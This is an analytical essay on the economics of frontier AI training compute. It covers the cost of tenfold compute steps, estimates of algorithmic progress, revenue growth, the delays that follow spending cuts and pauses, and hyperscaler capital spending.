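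If final runs stayed at a tenth of research compute spending, a $5 billion run would come with $45 billion of other research compute. But final runs do not always grow with research spending. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's research compute spending was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A developer can also spend less on experiments if a competitor has already shown what works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this explanation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

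Staff add a good deal to the cost of each step. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues put research staff at 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost, counting company shares as pay. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 costs at $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for serving customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. A tenfold step in compute does not require ten times the staff, so the total cost rises somewhat less than tenfold.

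### The price of a tenfold step

Suppose a developer wants a model with ten times the effective compute of its last one. If it waits t years, while price-performance improves p-fold a year and algorithms become a times more efficient each year, the new run costs

10 / (p × a)ᵗ

times as much as the old one. The rate of hardware improvement is fairly well established. Cottier and colleagues use 1.38-fold a year, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives a historical fall in compute prices of about 30 percent a year, which is 1.43-fold. With p = 1.4, the cost relative to the old run is:

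| Wait | Better chips only | Algorithms also improve 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 year | 7.1 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 5.1 | 1.3 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

For a developer whose last run cost $500 million, the step costs $5 billion now. After a year it costs $3.6 billion with better chips alone, or $1.2 billion if algorithms also improve threefold. At that combined rate, the cost falls to $500 million after about 19 months. This assumes that algorithms keep improving whatever the developer spends, although a smaller budget for experiments could slow that improvement.

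According to Todd, chip rental prices rose by 30 percent over about four months in early 2026, the first sharp increase. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that had waited for cheaper chips and then had to rent at the higher price would have paid 13 times its old bill, instead of the expected 7 times, for ten times the compute.

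### How fast do algorithms improve?

After two years, a tenfold step costs nine times as much at the table's lowest rate of algorithmic progress as at its highest. Published estimates of that rate cover an even wider range, largely because they measure different things.

The figure of about 3-fold a year comes from pretraining. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed loss had fallen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats 3-fold as the central estimate and 2-fold to 6-fold as the plausible range. This measure excludes everything developers do after pretraining, including reinforcement learning.

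*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses benchmark scores, which do reflect those later stages, and gets 6-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms add 0.30 units of capability a year, and that multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168. A year of algorithmic progress is therefore worth 0.30 / 0.168 = 1.79 such multiplications, or e^1.79 ≈ 6 times as much compute. The result is very sensitive to the slope, which is the 0.168 units gained per multiplication. If compute grows fivefold a year, the same rise in capability gives about 3-fold with the slope for LLaMA 2 and about 20-fold with the slope for LLaMA 3.1.

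*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a 3-fold yearly gain from better algorithms, but in the cost of using models rather than training them. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Algorithms accounted for about 3-fold after the paper removed the fall in hardware prices and compared only open-weight models, to limit the effect of changing profit margins. The match with the pretraining estimate is a coincidence, since a method that makes a model cheaper to run may not make it cheaper to train.

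The highest figures describe how quickly others can catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, tracked how the least training compute any model had used to reach each capability level fell over time. The median rate of decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. Its author expects a decline of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

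These catch-up rates should not go into the formula for a frontier step. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, this requires the stronger model to exist already, so it cannot directly advance the frontier. With a = 16 in the formula, a tenfold step taken a year from now would cost less than half as much as today's run, which is hard to reconcile with what frontier developers pay.

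Some researchers think even 3-fold overstates the improvement in algorithms themselves. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla method of dividing compute between model size and data. Both changes help more at larger scale, so part of the apparent yearly progress may come from growing budgets. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) builds on this work and estimates that, apart from those two changes, the core learning method has improved less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. It attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and to adapting software to particular chips.

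The essay tests this account on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat seven years later costs $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost 6-fold, better learning methods 5-fold, software optimisation 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold. Excluding hardware, the cost fell 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The 600-fold total comes directly from the two training costs, but the breakdown is a guess by someone who has never trained a language model.

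3-fold seems the most reasonable figure for the price of a frontier step, though 2-fold and 6-fold are serious alternatives. The narrower definition matters little here, because a developer pays less whether the saving comes from a new learning method or from better data. It matters more for forecasting, because some savings, such as the one from switching to the Transformer, can't be repeated.

### Why old levels get cheaper and the frontier gets dearer

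The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance can fall quickly. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), training a system to recognise images in the ImageNet collection with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

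Frontier costs rise over the same period because the target moves. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold and algorithms 3-fold a year, repeating an old result gets 4.2 times cheaper each year. But frontier developers do not repeat old results. They increase training compute fivefold a year, and since each unit of compute is only 1.4 times cheaper, their bill grows by 5 / 1.4, or 3.6-fold. Starting from a $500 million run:

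| Year | Cost of the frontier run | Cost of matching the year-0 model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $1.8 billion | $120 million |
| 2 | $6.4 billion | $28 million |
| 3 | $23 billion | $7 million |

Only the last column accounts for better algorithms. At the frontier, developers use them to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. If developers stopped increasing compute and kept their old budgets, capability would still rise, but more slowly.

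By the table's figures, a competitor can match a $500 million model one year later for $120 million, and for less if it can use distillation. The developer must therefore earn back its investment while its lead lasts, or use the lead to win customers who stay.

### How small gains in reliability add up

Benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, on which each tenfold increase in training compute adds only a few points. *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* argues that these expensive increases are worth buying because most of the economic value lies in work that takes many steps, where small gains in accuracy at each step compound. If a model gets each step right with probability x, and the steps are independent, it completes k steps in a row with probability xᵏ.

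| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Longest task with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising the success rate per step, x, from 98 to 99 percent would hardly show on a benchmark of single steps, but it nearly triples the chance of finishing a 100-step task. The chance of finishing a task of k steps is xᵏ, so raising x by one percent raises that chance by about k percent, as long as k is not too large. A commenter corrected the post's original description of this as exponential growth, pointing out that xᵏ is only a power of x. The length of the longest feasible task, log(0.5) / log(x), does grow faster than x, and without limit as x approaches 1.

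The assumption of independent steps is questionable. A model that misunderstands a task at the start will fail however reliable its later steps are, and METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that this is common. On about two thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the six attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, that would happen on only about 3 percent of tasks. Many failures therefore seem to come from something the model cannot do rather than from accumulated slips, so slightly better reliability would not fix them.

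Even with compounding, task length grows more slowly than cost. By most of the estimates given earlier, ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks three to five times as long. If the developer buys the step immediately, those longer tasks would have to be worth ten times as much for value to keep pace with cost. If the developer waits a year and pays 2.4 times as much, they would have to be worth only 2.4 times as much.

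Whether value rises faster than task length depends on the work. If a person can divide a 40-hour project into one-hour pieces and needs ten minutes to set up and check each, a model that can do one-hour tasks already saves 33 of the 40 hours. A model that can do eight-hour tasks saves 39 hours if setup and checking still take ten minutes per piece, so the extra length adds little. If nobody knows how to divide the project, as with much scientific research, the weaker model saves nothing and the stronger one may save all 40 hours. The compounding argument is strongest for this kind of work.

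### What does a tenfold step buy?

Task length doesn't measure speed, cost or quality. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, tries to include all three for AI systems that already match top human experts. Redwood guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute from better algorithms could allow three times as many copies, each working 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among professionals. For example, a system as good as the 1,000th-best software engineer would become as good as the 50th-best. The extra copies and speed would together increase the total amount of work 3.75-fold.

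Redwood Research prefers a second version that measures quality in standard deviations, a measure of spread within a group, and puts the gain at about 1.2 per tenfold step. In a profession of two million people, moving from two standard deviations above the median to three takes someone from about 50,000th place to 2,700th. The evidence is thin. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation on human exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Each new version of OpenAI's reasoning models improved by a similar amount on programming contests and the AIME. Redwood Research calls these estimates speculative, and better exam results may not mean better performance on the job.

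The estimate also mixes two ways of achieving the step. Better algorithms can reduce the compute a model needs to run, which allows more copies on the same chips. A developer that instead trains a larger model with ten times the compute gets a better model that takes more compute to run, so it would also need more chips to run the extra copies.

The value of additional quality varies between fields. Redwood Research argues that the best AI researchers at a company are far more productive than the typical one, so further gains in quality should remain valuable in AI research for some time. In other jobs, a worker much better than the best human might achieve little more than the best human.

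### Revenue and the case against further steps

Customers' payments measure value more directly. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. That is growth of about 4.5-fold a year, faster than training costs grew by either estimate. The sum is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

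Revenue has to cover the cost of running the models before it can pay for training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion of it on serving customers. The remaining $1.8 billion covered less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on research compute, so investors paid for the rest. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reportedly overtaken its compute spending, reaching an annual rate of $65 billion, compared with close to $40 billion a year for compute in the third quarter. That comparison leaves out staff and other costs.

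This is good evidence that past steps were worth buying, though it does not isolate the effect of extra training compute. Revenue also grows as more people adopt existing models, and You and Bye expect it would keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving. Better methods also contributed. GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a developer paying mainly for scale. Its technical gains matched the scaling laws, but OpenAI discontinued it, so a step can deliver the expected improvement and still not be worth its price to customers.

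Past growth does not guarantee that value will stay ahead of cost. You and Bye compare the recent surge with the one after ChatGPT's launch, when revenue grew more than tenfold in a year before growth slowed to threefold a year. Coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold in late 2025, and growth could slow again unless agents for other kinds of work do the same. Growth may already be slowing, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but then took about four months to double again. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either growth will slow before then or AI will transform the economy.

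Each tenfold step multiplies the compute bill whether or not customers want the result. A developer can keep buying steps for a while after their value begins to lag behind their cost, as long as each one earns back more than it cost. It can also borrow against expected revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that the leading developers are planning infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits, but that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint they hit. That depends on investors continuing to expect growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut their spending sharply if revenue disappoints. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow, and progress would depend more on better algorithms.

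## How a percentage cut turns into a delay

If companies cut their spending on AI, their models still improve, but each capability level arrives later than planned. At recent rates of progress, a developer that loses half its training compute falls about three months behind, and one that loses 90 percent falls about ten months behind. A lasting cut in the growth of spending eventually causes longer delays than these, because the delay increases with each further capability level. These figures assume that algorithms improve at the same rate however much the developer spends.

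### A one-off cut

A level cut reduces compute by a fixed fraction, after which it grows at the old rate. Suppose that effective compute E grows smoothly:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(gt)

Here t is time in years and g is the continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, g = ln 15 = 2.71. Cutting compute by a fraction f multiplies E by (1 − f) from then on. The developer reaches each milestone d years late, where d is the time it takes growth to make up the missing fraction:

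(1 − f) × e^(gd) = 1, and so d = −ln(1 − f) / g

For a 50 percent cut, −ln(0.5) is 0.69, and 0.69 / 2.71 is 0.26 years, or about three months. The table gives the delay in months when training compute grows 5-fold a year:

| Cut in compute | No algorithmic progress | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
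| 75% | 10.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 17.2 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| 99% | 34.3 | 20.4 | 14.1 |

A 75 percent cut is two halvings, so it causes twice the delay of a 50 percent cut. Small cuts cause very little delay. A developer that loses 10 percent of its compute falls about two weeks behind if algorithms improve 3-fold a year.

The 10-fold rate is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and is meant to include gains from every stage of training. The 80 percent interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, and a halving causes a delay of 3.6 months at the low end and 1.5 months at the high end. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay because the developer makes up the missing factor of two sooner. The capability lost at any given date stays the same, because the developer still has half the effective compute it would otherwise have had.

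The delay depends on the growth rate around the date of the milestone, not the rate on the day of the cut. Suppose algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year, but growth in training compute slows from 5-fold a year to 1.4-fold a year by 2030. A developer that stays at half its planned compute would reach a 2027 milestone 3.1 months late and a 2030 milestone 5.8 months late.

### Why the slope cancels

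The delay formula does not include b, the number of points that a tenfold step adds to a score. With a logarithmic return, halving compute lowers the score at any given date by b × log₁₀ 2. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the score also rises by b × log₁₀ 15 each year. Dividing the loss by the yearly gain gives the delay:

d = (b log₁₀ 2) / (b log₁₀ 15) = 0.30 / 1.18 = 0.26 years

The table works this out for the two benchmarks on which Epoch AI compared scores with compute, and for the Epoch Capabilities Index:

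| Measure | Points per tenfold step | Points lost by halving compute | Points gained per year | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 3.6 | 14.1 | 3.1 |
| MATH, hardest level | 17 | 5.1 | 20.0 | 3.1 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 9 | 2.7 | 10.6 | 3.1 |

A developer can therefore estimate the delay without knowing how much capability each step adds. It needs that slope only to estimate how much lower its scores will be in the meantime.

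This works only if g is known separately. An analyst who infers g from how fast scores rise also needs b. The index has risen by 14 points a year, not 10.6. At 9 points per tenfold step, that rise would imply that effective compute grows 36-fold a year, and a halving would then cause a delay of 2.3 months. The lowest and highest slopes that Ho and colleagues found for the three LLaMA families give delays ranging from under two months to almost three.

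The delay is similar when capability is measured by task length. With an elasticity of task length to compute of 0.62, halving compute shortens the tasks a model can complete by 35 percent. METR's time horizons have been growing tenfold a year, so a developer would make up that loss in about 2.2 months.

### When returns flatten

The delay formula holds as long as capability always rises with effective compute, whether the curve is a logarithm, an S-curve or a power law with a floor. Each capability level then corresponds to one level of effective compute, so a developer that reaches that level of compute three months late also reaches the capability three months late, however steep the curve is at that point.

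The number of points lost does depend on the shape of the curve. The S-curve used earlier describes a benchmark that gains 12 points per tenfold increase in compute in the middle of the curve. On that curve, halving compute lowers a score of 50 percent by 3.6 points and a score of 90 percent by 1.4 points. Using the middle slope to estimate losses near the top would more than double the estimate.

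Mixing slopes from different parts of the curve also distorts the delay. At 90 percent, the score on this benchmark rises only about 5 points a year, even with effective compute growing 15-fold. Dividing the old loss of 3.6 points by the current gain of 5 points a year would give a delay of more than eight months instead of three.

The formula for turning a spending cut into a delay fails when scores have a ceiling. If errors in a test's answer key keep every model below 95 percent, no developer ever reaches 96, so a cut can't delay that score. The formula also fails if capability depends on something other than compute and algorithms. A developer that cuts thinking time along with training compute loses points for both.

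### A lasting cut in growth

A growth cut lowers the rate at which compute grows instead of its level. If a milestone is T years away at growth rate g, effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(gT) to reach it. At a lower rate g′, this takes

T′ = T × g / g′

The delay is T × (g / g′ − 1), so it is proportional to the distance.

For example, suppose a developer's spending on training grows 3-fold a year (about the pace of OpenAI's total compute spending), price-performance grows 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 3 × 1.4 × 3 = 12.6-fold a year. If spending stops growing, effective compute still grows 4.2-fold a year. Progress slows by a factor of ln 12.6 / ln 4.2, or about 1.8, so a milestone that was three years away is now 5.3 years away.

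| Milestone originally due in | Spending growth falls to 2-fold a year | Falls to 1.5-fold | Spending stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 3 years | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| 5 years | 6.0 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| 10 years | 11.9 | 13.8 | 17.7 |

At these growth rates, each year of frozen spending puts the developer another 5.2 months behind its original path. A one-off halving puts it 3.3 months behind, and that delay does not grow. The freeze causes no delay at first, but in less than eight months its delay exceeds that of the halving.

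Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern in their model of a compute slowdown. Under OpenAI's spending projections, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and delays are longer for longer tasks. They also assume that slower compute growth slows algorithmic progress, so their delays are longer than this formula would give.

The same arithmetic makes long-range forecasts sensitive to the growth rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated when developers would have enough effective compute for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Tom Davidson's 2023 update to the model moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms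 improved much faster than they assumed. Counting from 2020, the formula shortens Davidson's 23 years to 23 × ln 3.6 / ln 10.7 = 12.4 years, which gives 2032. John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's full model and got 2030.

### Nesov's estimate of a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov estimated the effect of a real funding limit in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and it planned to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer ones at its Abilene site in 2026. By Nesov's figures, that is a 160-fold increase in computing speed in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of such systems was rising 2.35-fold a year, which would bring it to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2030 cost would be unaffordable unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

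If budgets stop growing, training compute grows only as price-performance improves, by about 1.4-fold a year. The growth-cut formula gives a slowdown factor of ln 3.55 / ln 1.4, or about 3.8, close to the 3.7 that Nesov reports. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years, until about 2050.

In the discussion under the post, Nesov and a commenter settled on growth of about 1.55-fold a year, because the largest companies could still raise their budgets by about 10% a year. This moves the date earlier, to 2045. Another commenter pointed out that chip companies pay for better designs out of their sales, so if sales stopped growing, price-performance might also improve more slowly, which would push the date later.

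These dates account only for hardware, and capability progress would slow much less if algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 10.7-fold a year before 2028 and 4.2-fold afterwards, so progress would slow by a factor of 1.65 instead of 3.8. Developers would repeat the progress of 2022 to 2028 in about ten years, by 2038. If hardware price-performance also stopped improving, the factor would still be only 2.2. Most of the gap between 2038 and 2050 therefore depends on whether algorithms keep improving during a freeze in compute.

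Progress might also continue at its old pace for a while after compute growth slows. One commenter expected that if growth slowed sharply by 2029, the effect would become obvious only around 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn how to use much larger systems. The formula leaves out this lag, so it can put the start of the slowdown too early.

Nesov considered the slowdown possible but did not particularly expect it. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has since reached an annual rate of $105 billion, which makes an early freeze less likely, but a $770 billion system would still cost about seven years of revenue at that rate.

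### Temporary cuts and catching up

A developer may later restore its spending. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens when a leading developer stops enlarging its training runs and then resumes. In one, the developer catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it resumes at the old rate and never makes up the lost time. AI Impacts thinks the real outcome would fall somewhere between the two.

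Suppose a developer freezes its training compute for a year while algorithms keep improving 3-fold. At the end of the year, it has a fifth of the compute it had planned, so it is ln 5 / ln 15 = 0.59 years behind, or about seven months. The lasting delay depends on how fast its compute grows afterwards:

| Growth in training compute after the freeze | Time until it is back on its old path | Delay to a milestone originally due one year after the freeze ends |
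|---|---|---|
| Immediate jump to the planned level | None | None |
| 25-fold a year | 1 year | None |
| 10-fold a year | 2.3 years | 3 months |
| 5-fold a year, the old rate | Never | 7 months |

Raising the growth rate from 5-fold to 10-fold a year takes considerable effort, and a developer that manages it still needs more than two years to recover from a one-year freeze.

People who study pauses in AI development use "overhang" to mean the progress a developer could quickly make after a restriction ends. They worry that a burst of progress would leave less time to study each new generation of models. *Against argument from overhang risk*, written in 2023, argues that the burst would be small because a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that advances AI, including chip research, chip production, supporting infrastructure and new researchers. Rebuilding these could take about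 as long as building them would have taken without the pause.

A commenter replied that a three-year pause would allow the next training run to be about 32,000 times larger. The estimate assumed three generations of chips, each four times better (64-fold), an equal gain from algorithms, and spending power that doubled every year (8-fold). The first two assumptions look far too high. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, with the same growth in spending power, the total over three years is about 600-fold. Without the pause, spending growing 3-fold a year would have raised effective compute about 2,000-fold. A developer that made the 600-fold jump immediately after the pause would therefore still be behind its original path, but the increase would be extremely abrupt.

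How much of the lost progress a developer recovers depends largely on which activities had stopped. If a rule capped only the largest training runs, chip companies would keep selling to other customers and researchers would keep testing ideas at smaller scale. Another commenter guessed that this kind of pause would leave about 90 percent of the overhang. If investors withdrew their money instead, chip factories and data centres would go unbuilt. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can buy chips in about half a year but needs one to two years for a $3 billion data centre. A new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years.

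Experience is also hard to recover quickly. AI Impacts argues that a 10²⁸ FLOP training run would go better if the developer had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. A paused developer also misses the revenue, talent and useful data that better models bring in. AI Impacts looked for similar cases in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, but regards it as unknown whether AI would grow extremely fast after a pause. Full recovery seems unlikely after a long funding cut, but much more plausible after a short halt in which the developer keeps its chips and staff.

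### Developers with a tenth of the compute

Nobody has tested a 90 percent compute cut on a leading developer, but some companies already compete with about a tenth as much compute as a leader. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a tenfold gap should put a developer about ten months behind.

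The actual gap is somewhat smaller. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on its capabilities index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This is a rough test, because the average covers all Chinese developers, some of which have more compute than MiniMax or Z.ai. At 15-fold annual growth, a seven-month lag means a roughly fivefold gap in effective compute.

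Copying probably accounts for part of the difference, since a follower can reproduce a leader's methods and distill its models. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective, but not ten times. For example, Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text. If copying accounted for a factor of three, the remaining gap would delay a follower by 5.3 months. MIRI measured a 16-fold yearly rate of catch-up progress, which gives a delay of 6.3 months when a follower's compute also grows 5-fold a year.

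Copying also takes time. Epoch AI notes that even if a follower understood a new method on the day a leader released it, the follower would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. This may be one reason the gap has never fallen below four months.

A company that cuts its budget while its rivals keep spending could make up part of the delay in this way. If every leading developer lost 90 percent of its compute at once, there would be no stronger model to distill. The full ten months is therefore a better estimate for an industry-wide cut than the seven months in the Chinese data.

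### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume a steady growth rate, but growth may slow even without a spending cut. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that trend may end after 2027. Without that third, measured on a logarithmic scale, 5-fold yearly growth would fall to 2.9-fold. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, halving compute would then cause a delay of 3.8 months instead of 3.1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if 5-fold yearly growth instead continues until 2030, training runs would be about 3,000 times larger than today's. For a developer that loses half its compute, the level-cut formula requires normal growth for only a few months around the date of a milestone.

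For the delays in these tables to be right, algorithms must also improve at the same rate after the cut as before it. If most of the measured algorithmic progress comes from growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the delays are too short.

The formulas assume that training keeps a fixed share of the developer's compute, but a company can protect its most important run. OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of its spending on research compute in 2024, so it could have lost half of that spending and still done those runs at full size. It would have had to cancel experiments or delay other models instead, and later models would probably have suffered from the missing research.

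Capability also reaches customers in separate releases, whereas the formulas describe smooth growth. If a developer releases a new model every six months, a three-month delay might make one release slightly weaker, or it might push a particular ability into the next release, six months later.

f is the fraction of compute lost, not the fraction of spending cut. A developer that halves its purchases of new chips still has the chips it already owns, so at first it loses much less than half its compute.

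## How a cut in capital spending reaches the training run

When technology companies cut their capital spending, the compute available for training falls later, and usually by less, because the chips they already own keep running and data centres under construction still open. If capacity would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year, halving chip purchases leaves it 31 percent below plan after one year and 43 percent below after two. The leading developers could protect their training runs for perhaps another year by taking compute from other uses. The shortfall would be smaller if chip prices fell and larger if chips were in short supply.

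### Current spending and what could end its growth

Most of the money for AI chips comes from a few very large cloud and internet companies, often called hyperscalers. Their capital spending, or capex, pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, capex at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown by 70 percent a year since early 2023 and will reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continues. Bogaart and colleagues reported in June that first-quarter spending was within $1 billion of that projection, and the same trend would pass $1 trillion in 2027. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the same companies without Oracle spent over $210 billion from July to September 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full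 year.

Only part of this money buys AI chips. Silicon Canals cites an estimate by the research firm CreditSights that about 75 percent of hyperscaler capex in 2026 would go to AI infrastructure. Google put about 65 percent of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure into servers and networking, and the rest into data centres. If all AI infrastructure spending were split this way, about half of capex (0.75 × 0.65) would buy AI hardware. A company could therefore cut its capex by a tenth without ordering fewer chips.

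Some capacity hardly appears in capex. Meta has committed to pay a fifth of the $41 billion cost of two data centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the sites once they open in 2028 and 2029. Capex can also fall for reasons unrelated to demand. Microsoft lowered its 2026 figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that training compute could grow another 125-fold by 2030 without running into hard limits on energy, chips or data. It also warns that disappointing revenue could slow this growth, because consumers' average trust in AI is low and many businesses have difficulty adopting it.

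Revenue has grown quickly since then, but the hyperscalers have less cash to spare. Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, the free cash flow of Fitzgerald's four companies (the cash left after capex) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion a year. At Amazon, Google and Meta it was negative in the latest quarter. Further growth in capex will therefore depend more on borrowing and outside investors. According to S&P Global (2026), such a cycle usually turns when the next investment no longer earns more than it costs to finance, and a period of lower investment follows.

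### Purchases and the chips already installed

Each year's purchases add to the stock of chips that companies already run. Suppose capacity grows by a factor G each year and no chips retire. If purchases fall by a fraction f below plan and stay there, then after t years

shortfall in capacity = f × (1 − G^(−t))

The bracket is the share of planned capacity that companies would have bought since the cut without it. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year, which gives a recent value for G. At that rate, companies starting with 100 units would add 160 in the next year. If they buy half as many, they finish with 180 units instead of 260, or 31 percent less.

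| Years after the cut | Planned capacity | Capacity with purchases halved | Shortfall | Months behind plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 161 | 131 | 19% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 260 | 180 | 31% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 676 | 388 | 43% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 1,758 | 929 | 47% | 8.0 |
| Long run | | | 50% | 8.7 |

The last column applies to hardware alone. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute is only about two months behind after one year, three months behind after two, and never more than about four months behind.

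The result depends only modestly on G. Epoch AI estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the shortfall would be 35 percent after one year, and the lag would never exceed seven months. The lower rate is probably the better guide to the next few years. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with Epoch AI's figure of roughly 6-fold in 2023. If purchases grow at a steady rate, the whole stock eventually grows at that rate too, because older chips make up a shrinking share of it.

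For the same reason, ignoring the retirement of old servers introduces little error. Google expects its servers to last about six years. At 2.6-fold annual growth, total capacity six years ago was 0.3 percent of today's. Retirement would matter much more if growth stopped for several years.

Capex growth may also stall without a sudden cut. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows forecasts that rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If a fixed share of that money buys chips, and each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, capacity would grow 2.2-fold in 2027 but only 1.6-fold in 2030. By the end of 2030 it would be about 10 times its level at the end of 2026, compared with 46 times if it had grown 2.6-fold a year. Hardware would be 19 months behind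 that trend, and the gap would still be widening. Such forecasts may be too low, since the companies' own plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October.

### Construction times

The lead time of a project is the time between planning it and putting it to use. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow with the amount a developer invests in compute:

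| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

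The middle column shows the scale at which each constraint begins to bind, so $300 billion is not the price of a factory. Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, though they think it could plausibly add as little as four months. Build times vary widely between projects. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site will take four to five years.

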